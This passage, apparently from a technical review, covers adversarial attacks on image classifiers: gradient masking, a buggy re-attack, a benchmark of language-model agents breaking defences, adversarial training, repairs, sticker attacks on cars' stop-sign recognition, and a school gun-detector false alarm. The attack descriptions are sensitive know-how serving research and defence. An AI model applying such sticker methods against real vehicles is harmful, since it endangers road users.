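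When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the defence with effectively no limit on the change to the image, the attack drew recognisable features of the target object. This was further evidence for the defence, because attacks on robust classifiers often do the same. It also suggested that the attack was following useful gradients, so a tester who checked only whether the classifier failed at an unlimited budget might have found nothing wrong.

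Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did find masking. When they planted adversarial examples in the way described above, the original attack found only 60% of them. They also plotted the loss around a picture. The surface was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they fixed the random choices.

CrossMax also made the defence harder to attack. It uses the third-highest score for each label, which comes from a single layer, and that layer can change as the picture changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, so that the attacker's target would keep changing. But the slopes probably also describe only a small part of the network at any one time. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table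 shows how robust accuracy changed as they added this and other standard techniques.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
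| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The re-examination used only 100 test images for each collection, so its final figures have a sampling error of about three points, which is small next to the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. A more serious limitation is that it tested the version produced by the public code. The 72% came from a larger model that the defence's designers hadn't released, so nobody outside the original team has checked that number directly.

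The first version of the re-examination was wrong. In November 2024, Zhang and three co-authors reported that the defence's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce this result and found a bug in their code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code measured the permitted change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. A brightness value of 120 could move by 8 levels in the first round and by a total of almost 16 after the second. After the last round, the permitted change could be as much as 160 levels, enough to take the value to black or to full brightness.

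The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December and published a corrected version, which also includes results from a separate team that was attacking the defence at the same time. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program. This check would have easily caught the bug, which broke the one rule every attack has to follow.

Fort still considers the defence's remaining robustness meaningful. He tested a stronger version with a properly limited attack and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% but less than half of the original 48%, and a better attack could lower it further.

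He also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as failures. In a lecture, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, just as the classifier had. If people change their answer too, the picture no longer meets the definition of an adversarial example. This is a fair objection to the assumption that changes within 8/255 never matter to a person. But two pictures aren't enough to tell how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their changes looked like anything recognisable. To find out, someone would need to show people a random sample of the successful attacks and count how many change people's answers.

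### Getting language models to do it

Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence now requires only the rigorous application of known ideas. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language-model agents can do this. Each agent gets the code of a defence and 1,000 images to alter. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers and 24 exercises from a self-study course, which are published defences rewritten to be as simple as possible. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's robust accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

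The ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 3.5 Sonnet only 13%. The preprint, which didn't include Opus 4, reported a best single result of 21% on the real defences.

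In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps to show where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run on an image in the required form. It obtained gradients from 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and made an iterated attack work on 11. So a large part of the difficulty was ordinary programming, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library. But when a defence masked its gradients, the agents could take steps along them but never worked out why the steps didn't help. The best attempt on Ensemble Everything Everywhere lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, whereas human experts lowered it to 11%.

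Some of the 63% of defences outside the 37% may still be unsound, but the agents may not have been able to reach 100%. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison kept about four fifths of its clean accuracy under attack, so even a much stronger attack might never bring it below half. The benchmark includes some adversarially trained classifiers, which may be impossible to "break" in this sense.

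The models are also old by now. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists only the models from the preprint, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how well current agents would do. They would probably do better, particularly at the programming. The preprint's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers could afford to run one before they publish. They would learn something important if the agent broke the defence, but very little if it failed.

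### Fewer images and fewer steps

A test can also be weak because a stronger one would take too long. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for classifiers that have already been adversarially trained. The layer compares a picture's internal features with typical features for each label, which it computes partly from the other pictures being processed at the same time. Robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 5.6 points for every classifier tested.

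Wang tested the new layer carefully in some ways, acknowledging that it masks gradients, attacking two substitutes with usable gradients and also running a black-box attack. But with only one graphics card, Wang used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of the standard 100, and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Wang notes that some borderline images therefore survive, and estimates that this makes the scores about half a point higher than on the leaderboard.

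Wang argues that the comparisons are still fair because the classifiers with and without the new layer went through the same test. That would be true if 40 steps were equally adequate for both, but this is doubtful because the new layer is designed to be harder to attack, and extra steps helped defeat Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is about ten pictures out of 2,500, and attacks that stopped too early could easily account for it. The largest gain would be much harder to explain this way.

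Both shortcuts, the reduced number of steps and the omitted attack, follow the published code for the classifier that Wang lists as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Wang cut steps on the grounds that vulnerable pictures usually fail early and more steps rarely change the result for robust ones. This may well hold for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, but a new type of defence needs its own check. A designer could attack a few hundred of the surviving pictures for 1,000 steps.

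### Which defences get a second look

These results may not show that nearly every defence is broken, though Zhang and colleagues come close to saying so. They write that defences without adversarial training or a guarantee "all end up broken without exception". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them.

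Researchers choose which defences to re-examine. They have little reason to spend weeks on one that looks sound, and they may never publish a failed attempt to break it. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defences, of which 211 were clearly distinct and had public code. They got the code from only 46 to run. Most of the others failed for mundane reasons, such as outdated software. Thirty-odd broken defences are therefore a small and unrepresentative part of the literature, and most of the rest may never get an independent test.

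Researchers may choose to re-examine defences they already suspect are weak, which would make the failure rate look too high. Athalye and colleagues best protected against this bias by taking every defence at one conference that met a stated rule, so suspicion can't have influenced the choice. Their attacks broke seven of the nine defences at least partly. The sample is small, though, and comes from a single year, before designers knew what to look for.

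Leaderboards provide another sample of defences that weren't chosen because someone suspected them. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) ran automatically assembled combinations of attacks on 45 top defences from RobustBench. For 29 of them, the attacks were more successful than the best known result, so most of the scores were too high, though not necessarily by much. A similar combination by Scionis and colleagues lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points at most, far less than a fall from 62% to 11%.

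These cases make it reasonable to trust a new kind of defence less than another version of adversarial training, though they don't give a failure rate for defences in general. If a high AutoAttack score is the only evidence for the new defence, a developer should expect its true robust accuracy to be lower, possibly close to zero, until someone who wants to break the defence has tried.

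## Retraining experiments: what gets fixed and at what cost

Adversarial training, the usual fix for failures found by adversarial attack, takes a lot of compute. Failures that people find can be much easier to fix, sometimes with a few hundred extra photographs.

### Six hundred photographs

Gao and colleagues tried this on ViT-H/14, the classifier that labelled a kitchen counter "microwave". They took 20 pictures from each of the 30 failing topics, in six classes, from their comparison of AdaVision with Domino. They then fine-tuned the classifier on all 600, continuing its training briefly and in small steps so that it would keep most of what it had already learned. They fine-tuned a second copy on 600 pictures returned by a search for plain phrases such as "an image of banana". The table gives each version's accuracy, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned ones.

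| Test pictures | Before | After 600 generic pictures | After 600 pictures from failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, new pictures from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 topics, pictures from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failing topics in the same six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

Retraining on the targeted pictures raised accuracy on the 30 topics by 18.6 points, while retraining on generic pictures raised it by 9.9. The testers' work therefore accounts for 8.7 points, a little under half of the improvement. The error rate on these topics was 8.8% with the targeted pictures, about half the 17.5% with the generic ones.

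Retraining also reduced failures that the training pictures didn't cover, such as those on curling brooms and lemons with a smiley face drawn on them. All 600 pictures carried one of six labels, though, so the network may simply have become more likely to output those labels. Outputting "broom" more often would improve its results on every topic that contains a broom.

Gao and colleagues checked for this with 19 control topics, such as a kitchen with a microwave and black tea without lemon, which resemble the failing topics but have a different right answer. Accuracy on these was 91.3% before fine-tuning and either 91.9% or 91.2% afterwards (the paper gives both figures), so the network evidently hadn't started applying the failing topics' labels to similar images.

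The unchanged ImageNet score is limited evidence that retraining did no harm. Six classes make up 0.6% of ImageNet, so the 5.2-point improvement on them moves the overall score by only 0.03 points. Harm to a dozen neighbouring classes, such as mops or consomme, would be just as hard to see in that score. Gao and colleagues had also chosen the learning rate and other settings because, in earlier trials, these settings reduced ImageNet accuracy only slightly, so the score stayed close to the original partly by design.

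Each run trained for only five steps, with 16 pictures in each batch. If a step means one batch, each run used at most 80 of the 600 pictures.

The experiment covered six classes and a single round of testing. Nobody searched the repaired classifier with AdaVision again, so its new weak points are unknown. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller networks may lose more of what they had learned, and suggest mixing ordinary training pictures into the new ones to prevent this. They didn't repair the detector that missed snowy stop signs, because a detector is trained on boxes drawn around objects and the testers had recorded only whether it found the sign.

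### The adversarial training loop

In adversarial training, the attack supplies the pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network $f_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over pictures and their labels. The attacker solves the problem in brackets, and the developer looks for parameters that keep the resulting worst-case loss low on average.

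Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for millions of pictures, so the program settles for a short attack and alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and give each a random change within the budget.
2. Run projected gradient descent for ten steps, moving each brightness value by up to 2/255 per step.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
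4. Discard the altered pictures and start again with the next batch.

Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value across the whole permitted range, which is 16/255 wide at the usual budget. Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss called TRADES, which counts performance on both the unaltered and the altered pictures. The developer adjusts its setting to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

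The ten attack steps make each round of training take nine times as much computation as normal. Like a training step, each attack step runs the network forwards and backwards, but it needs gradients only for the pixels, not the parameters, which is presumably why the factor isn't higher.

Adversarial training takes less computation when each attack uses a single step instead of several. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached a robust accuracy of 22.68% under AutoAttack, close to the 23.78% from ten-step training. At 32/255, one-step training scored 0.00% and ten-step training 4.13%. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to make the single-step attack fail, much as a defence that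 masks gradients does, but remains vulnerable to longer attacks. Adding a penalty to the training loss raised the one-step method's accuracy at 32/255 to 3.46%.

Ten-step training has a problem that develops more slowly, called robust overfitting. After a certain point, the network keeps improving on attacked versions of its training pictures while its robust accuracy on new pictures falls. A developer can stop the training early or add more training pictures.

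### More pictures and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers make more with image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much the size of the network, the number of pictures and the quality of the generator each contribute. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million pictures from each of seven generators. With a few exceptions, a network in these runs used each picture only once, which leaves little opportunity for robust overfitting. They then fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

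$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, leaving $E$ as the floor. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, and a better generator lowers $E$.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 70.69% robust accuracy, used too large a network and too few training images. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59%. The largest run used 500 million training samples, about one in eight of which were real CIFAR-10 images, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

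Further progress this way looks slow. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect pictures, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The record run used over $10^{21}$ operations. The details of an extrapolation by a factor of up to a billion deserve little trust, but it is easier to believe the nearer prediction that each extra point will take far more computation than the last.

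### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

One possible reason for the floor is that some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. Fort had argued this about his own defence, based on two pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues collected all 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and the vision-language model GPT-4 then tried to label them.

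The three people were right about 64% of the time. The researchers classed 727 pictures as invalid because too few of the four labellers had recognised them. In 39% of these, most of the people had made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like a different class, such as a dog instead of a cat. Excluding all 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

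The attacks can't account for all 727 cases. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the results imply that the same three people also misread at least a tenth of the unaltered versions. Three people is a small sample, and all three were members of the research team. The correction also applies only to this network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changes computed on a robust network are more likely to fool people, so fewer of the pictures that defeat an ordinary classifier should be invalid.

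They also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked pictures, which is close to the formula's plateau. The match may be a coincidence. The estimate assumes that people would get all of the other 7,371 pictures right, and it is based on changes aimed at a network. Nobody has computed changes aimed at the three people.

### The best result so far

The CIFAR-10 record in Bunzel's comparison, a robust accuracy of 75.28%, comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method adds a small operation after the layers of an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations of each internal feature around its average. This removes much of the disturbance that an attack causes but little useful information.

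The network has the same design as the 73.71% record holder and almost the same clean accuracy, so the added operation probably accounts for the gain of about 1.6 points. Some of that gain could be gradient masking, since a feature that doesn't change with small changes in the input has no slope for an attack to follow. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't need slopes, which makes a large overestimate less likely.

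Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. *Nasty Adversarial Training*, a more recent paper, still describes adversarial training as one of the two most effective defences that offer no guarantee, along with robust distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a robust one.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) have since reported a higher number in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*: 76.63% robust and 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without any adversarial training. Their network's units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours. The network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then learns the labels.

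This result isn't comparable with other records because the oscillators start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues had to use a different version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. A transfer attack, using adversarial examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, lowered the new network's accuracy to 70.59%. It did better than the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of a weak test. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

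They also found that changing each oscillator from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. They think the two-dimensional version is robust because its units are more tightly coupled. Another explanation is that the attack works on the four-dimensional version but fails on the two-dimensional one. Someone outside the team would need to attack the two-dimensional version to find out.

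### The price in ordinary accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits, but adversarial training usually reduces it on photographs. Papers on robust classifiers rarely report the size of this reduction because they compare each robust classifier with other robust ones.

Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 robust classifiers on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers, using published accuracy figures. For 94 of them, nobody had published a figure for an ordinary classifier of the same design, so Bunzel used one for a related design. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of classifiers in brackets.

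| Pictures and budget | All matches | Exact matches only | Clean and robust accuracy of the most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 at each value | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) | 93.6% and 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | −3.50 (20) | −4.04 (9) | 95.51% and 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 at each value | −17.47 (38) | −13.96 (10) | 75.13% and 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 at each value | −8.52 (30) | −8.52 (30) | 78.80% and 62.12% |

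The approximate matches make little difference on CIFAR-10, but the first CIFAR-100 figure looks wrong. Bunzel puts the best CIFAR-100 classifier 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which would give that counterpart an accuracy of 95.34%. This is exactly the figure used for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The average over the ten exact matches is therefore more trustworthy. (Some of the paper's captions are also wrong. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 64% clean accuracy, while the tables give an average of 87.49%.)

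The ImageNet figure may understate the accuracy lost through robust training, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from an older training recipe, and better recipes exist for the same networks. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, since the robust and ordinary versions often differ in their training data and other details.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, and that a robust one matches the CIFAR-10 averages, with 53.44% accuracy under attack and 7.59 points less than the ordinary one otherwise. If attackers alter a share $q$ of the pictures, the robust classifier makes fewer errors overall when

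$$53.44\,q > 7.59\,(1-q)$$

This requires $q$ to be above 12.4%, or about one picture in eight, and few classifiers face a rate that high. But this calculation counts all errors as equally bad, and a company might accept many misfiled holiday photographs to catch one forged identity document. The trade-off is harder for stop signs, because misreading an unaltered sign can also hurt someone.

### How far the repairs reach

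Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change it trained on. Scionis and colleagues saw this when they limited the sum of all changes instead of each one. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing program that runs attacks under three kinds of limit, on the grounds that a good score under one can hide a failure under another. A developer could include several kinds of attack in the training loop, but training would then need enough computation to run them all.

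Snow is even further from the perturbations used in training, because it changes a picture by far more than the training budget allows. Bunzel notes that AutoAttack scores may be a poor guide to performance on corrupted or unusual pictures. If a robust ImageNet classifier is 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary one on ordinary photographs, its accuracy would also have to fall by 8.5 points less in snow for the two to perform equally well there.

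Fine-tuning on AdaVision's topics helped with natural changes, at least for the six classes it covered. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on five test sets that differ from ImageNet, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The average for the six classes rose from 78.0% to 84.0%. Fine-tuning on generic pictures again produced much of the gain, reaching 82.1%, so the targeted pictures added 1.9 points.

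The benefit depended on the test set. On ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that an earlier classifier misclassified, training on the odd pictures raised accuracy on the six classes from 65.6% to 76.8%, compared with 71.2% after training on the generic pictures. On ImageNet V2, a newer test set intended to resemble the original, training on the generic pictures gave higher accuracy, at 71.7% compared with 69.4%. Training on odd pictures seems to help most with other odd pictures.

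Over all 1,000 classes, the average on the five sets rose by only half a point, from 77.7% to 78.2%. Training on images of bananas on counters did very little to help the network recognize fire trucks, so repairing the whole classifier this way would mean repeating the search for hundreds of classes.

Fixing one shortcut can also create another. Many pictures of a witch on a broom probably include a full moon. A network trained on 20 of them could learn that a moon means "broom" and still pass a test on other flying witches. The control topics included a witch with a cauldron, which would reveal this error only if some of those pictures also had a moon. Control topics test only for side effects that somebody has already thought of, so the repaired classifier needs another open-ended search.

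### Do robust classifiers agree with people?

Adversarial training might have a broader benefit if it made a network classify pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images on which robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. They took two classifiers and used an image generator to mix two classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". A search program then adjusted the image until one classifier was confident of the first label and the other of the second. Ten people judged each image and said how sure they were.

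The four targeted classifiers agreed with people at a near-chance rate even on images for which all ten people gave the same answer. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the two classifiers behind an image always choose different labels and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The four scores therefore have to average 50%, and they do. One classifier could still have scored far higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four stood out as closer to people, a weaker finding than "no better than a coin toss" suggests.

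Their test of 17 other robust classifiers doesn't have this problem, because the researchers hadn't used those classifiers to make the images. On average, the classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. Some of this gap must come from the choice of images, which the researchers designed to make similar classifiers disagree.

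The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training makes a network classify images more or less like people do. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments with small pictures in which people tended to agree with the robust classifier rather than an ordinary one. Among the 17 classifiers in this study, however, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more. A developer who wants human-like categories probably can't get them just by choosing a classifier that ranks higher on the leaderboard.

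### Repairs that leave the classifier alone

A developer doesn't always need to change the classifier. Gao and colleagues point out that engineers who know a driving system fails in unusual weather can deploy it with caution. Knowing about a failure may justify a rule about when to use the classifier or ignore its answer.

The simplest rule is to abstain when the highest softmax value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the road-sign classifier from the first section would abstain on both the original stop sign, which scored 0.867, and the altered version, where the top label, "speed limit", scored only 0.54. But an attacker who knows the threshold can keep altering the image until the wrong label scores above it, and adversarial examples often have very high confidence. A threshold works better for mistakes that no attacker caused, and only if the classifier is less confident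 when it is wrong. The developer has to check this on each failure group, since a network that associates counters with microwaves may give its wrong answer a very high score.

If the failures share a visible feature, the developer can detect that feature directly. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 signs are under snow and the classifier gets 20 of those wrong, as in the earlier example. A separate snow detector catches 45 of the 50 and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other signs. If the car hands every flagged sign to the driver, it avoids about 18 of the 20 errors. Counting the 199 false alarms, the driver gets about 14 requests for each error avoided on a snowy sign. That might be acceptable for someone sorting photographs at a desk, but a driver would soon stop paying attention.

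Human review also depends on the reviewer being able to see the right answer. The three people in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified about a third of the successful attacks, even though they did not also have to watch traffic. Larger photographs and ordinary mistakes should be easier to judge, but the reviewers still need to be tested.

Restricting use is cruder than retraining but easier to check. A developer could switch off sign reading whenever the temperature is near freezing, or let the program warn the driver but never brake. This gives up correct answers along with wrong ones, since the classifier in the example reads 60% of snowy signs correctly. Unlike retraining, it leaves the classifier's behaviour elsewhere unchanged, so the earlier test results still apply to the remaining cases. A weather restriction doesn't stop an attacker, who can attack in other weather.

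### Fresh pictures for the retest

The web has many copies and slightly cropped versions of the same photographs, so pictures collected for a retest may match ones used in training. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the test pictures with the training pictures using CLIP and treated any pair with a similarity above 0.95 as duplicates. They also collected the second set from Google, in case the repair had worked only on pictures from LAION-5B.

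Using a set of pictures to choose between versions of a network can inflate the winner's score, even if the network never trains on those pictures. Suppose a developer makes ten repaired versions of a classifier, all of which would get 90% of snowy signs right in the long run. On a test of 50 pictures, their scores will typically vary by about four points either way by chance, and the best of the ten will typically score around 96%. Reporting that score would overstate the chosen version's accuracy by about six points. Testing that version once on another 50 pictures removes this bias, although a score from so few pictures is still uncertain by several points.

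A developer who tries many training settings and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy may have picked the network that the attack used in testing is least able to fool. Rerunning that attack computes new changes to the pictures, but it doesn't remove the advantage the network gained from being chosen this way. The final check should use test pictures, and preferably an attack, that played no part in the choice.

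## Field trials and reports from systems in use

A classifier that passes its tests goes into a product, where it works alongside a camera, other software and people who act on its output. Each of these can cancel out a failure found in the laboratory or cause a new one. Researchers have attacked a few products, mostly cars that read traffic signs. Other evidence comes from news reports and inquiries into failures that no attacker caused.

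### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack uses black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues introduced RP2, an algorithm that computes a pattern meant to keep working as the viewpoint and other conditions change. When they put the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

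The stickers are plainly visible, so a budget of 8/255 does not apply to this attack. It also targeted a classifier, whereas a car needs an object detector. Lu and colleagues soon tested the same signs on standard detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed limit signs had consistently fooled the vision system of a commercial car in real driving. It remained unclear whether such attacks worked on cars in general, because the studies that used a real car each tested only one.

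### Four cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars. (A different Wang led the review of transfer attacks.) The four came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't say which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

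Researchers tested sign recognition in four cars with RP2, SIB and FTE, the three published attacks that had made signs undetectable in the physical world and had also worked on models other than the one they were computed on. The researchers computed each sticker on one of two public object detectors, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and used it as a transfer attack on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations in all.

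Each test took place on an empty rooftop car park on a sunny afternoon. The car drove towards the sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer success its designers reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
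|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognizes both kinds of sign, and both worked on all three approaches. So stickers computed with freely available software can make a current car miss a stop sign. But the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE never worked, although it had looked the strongest and had previously fooled a car of an unnamed model.

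Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the detectors used to compute them, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%).

However, the two averages measure slightly different things. Earlier researchers generally counted the share of video frames in which the attack worked, while the rooftop trial counted whole approaches to a sign. The trial also made only three approaches per combination, so an attack that works half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three times and the same chance of succeeding all three times. Some of the 28 combinations recorded as failures may therefore work occasionally.

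The trial also covers less of the market than the paper claims. The paper estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share drops to about 19%, and even this assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

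### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position.

This makes it much harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are $n$ such moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

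$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n$$

With ten moments, a sticker that works 90% of the time hides the sign from the car on only 35% of approaches. For an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough:

$$P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each moment were independent, a false sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment would fool the car on 65% of approaches. Real moments aren't independent, since a sticker that fails at 20 metres will probably fail at 19 too, but the chance of fooling the car is still higher over a whole approach than at a single moment. When the researchers included memory in their calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks, reported as 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the detector.

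The rooftop results fit the memory explanation less well. The one car that did not memorise signs could read only stop signs, and all six attacks on it failed. Two of six stop-sign attacks succeeded on another car, which does memorise stop signs. Memory may have protected the cars in other tests, but something else must have protected the first car. A likely reason is that its detector differs too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the stickers to transfer.

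The slow approach may also have favoured the cars. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and four and a half seconds at 25. A car with a memory would have far fewer chances to detect the sign at the higher speed, so a hiding attack might work better on a real street than on the rooftop. The trial didn't include false-sign attacks, which memory makes easier.

### A bag of crisps

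Gun-detection software has failed even when no one was trying to fool it. On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and one of them, Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, the program the county's schools use to scan security video for firearms, raised an alert. Police eventually arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the students.

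According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, seventeen minutes after the cancellation.

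The alert had passed one human check before it reached the district. Omnilert told CBS News, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff had verified and forwarded it within seconds. The company's reviewer therefore missed the detector's error. The district's reviewers caught it, but their correction did not reach the person who needed it.

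Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that 15 people had received the alert, according to The Banner's *IG says no bias found*. The principal opened the video on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand, which could have caused her to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. She told investigators that she noticed the message only after speaking to the police. The district said staff had been trained before the system went live, but it had no attendance records to show the investigators.

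The students sued in November 2026. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their claim that the principal overrode the cancellation. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports another claim from the complaint, that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the alert did carry that rating, it may have made the picture more persuasive to whoever looked at it next.

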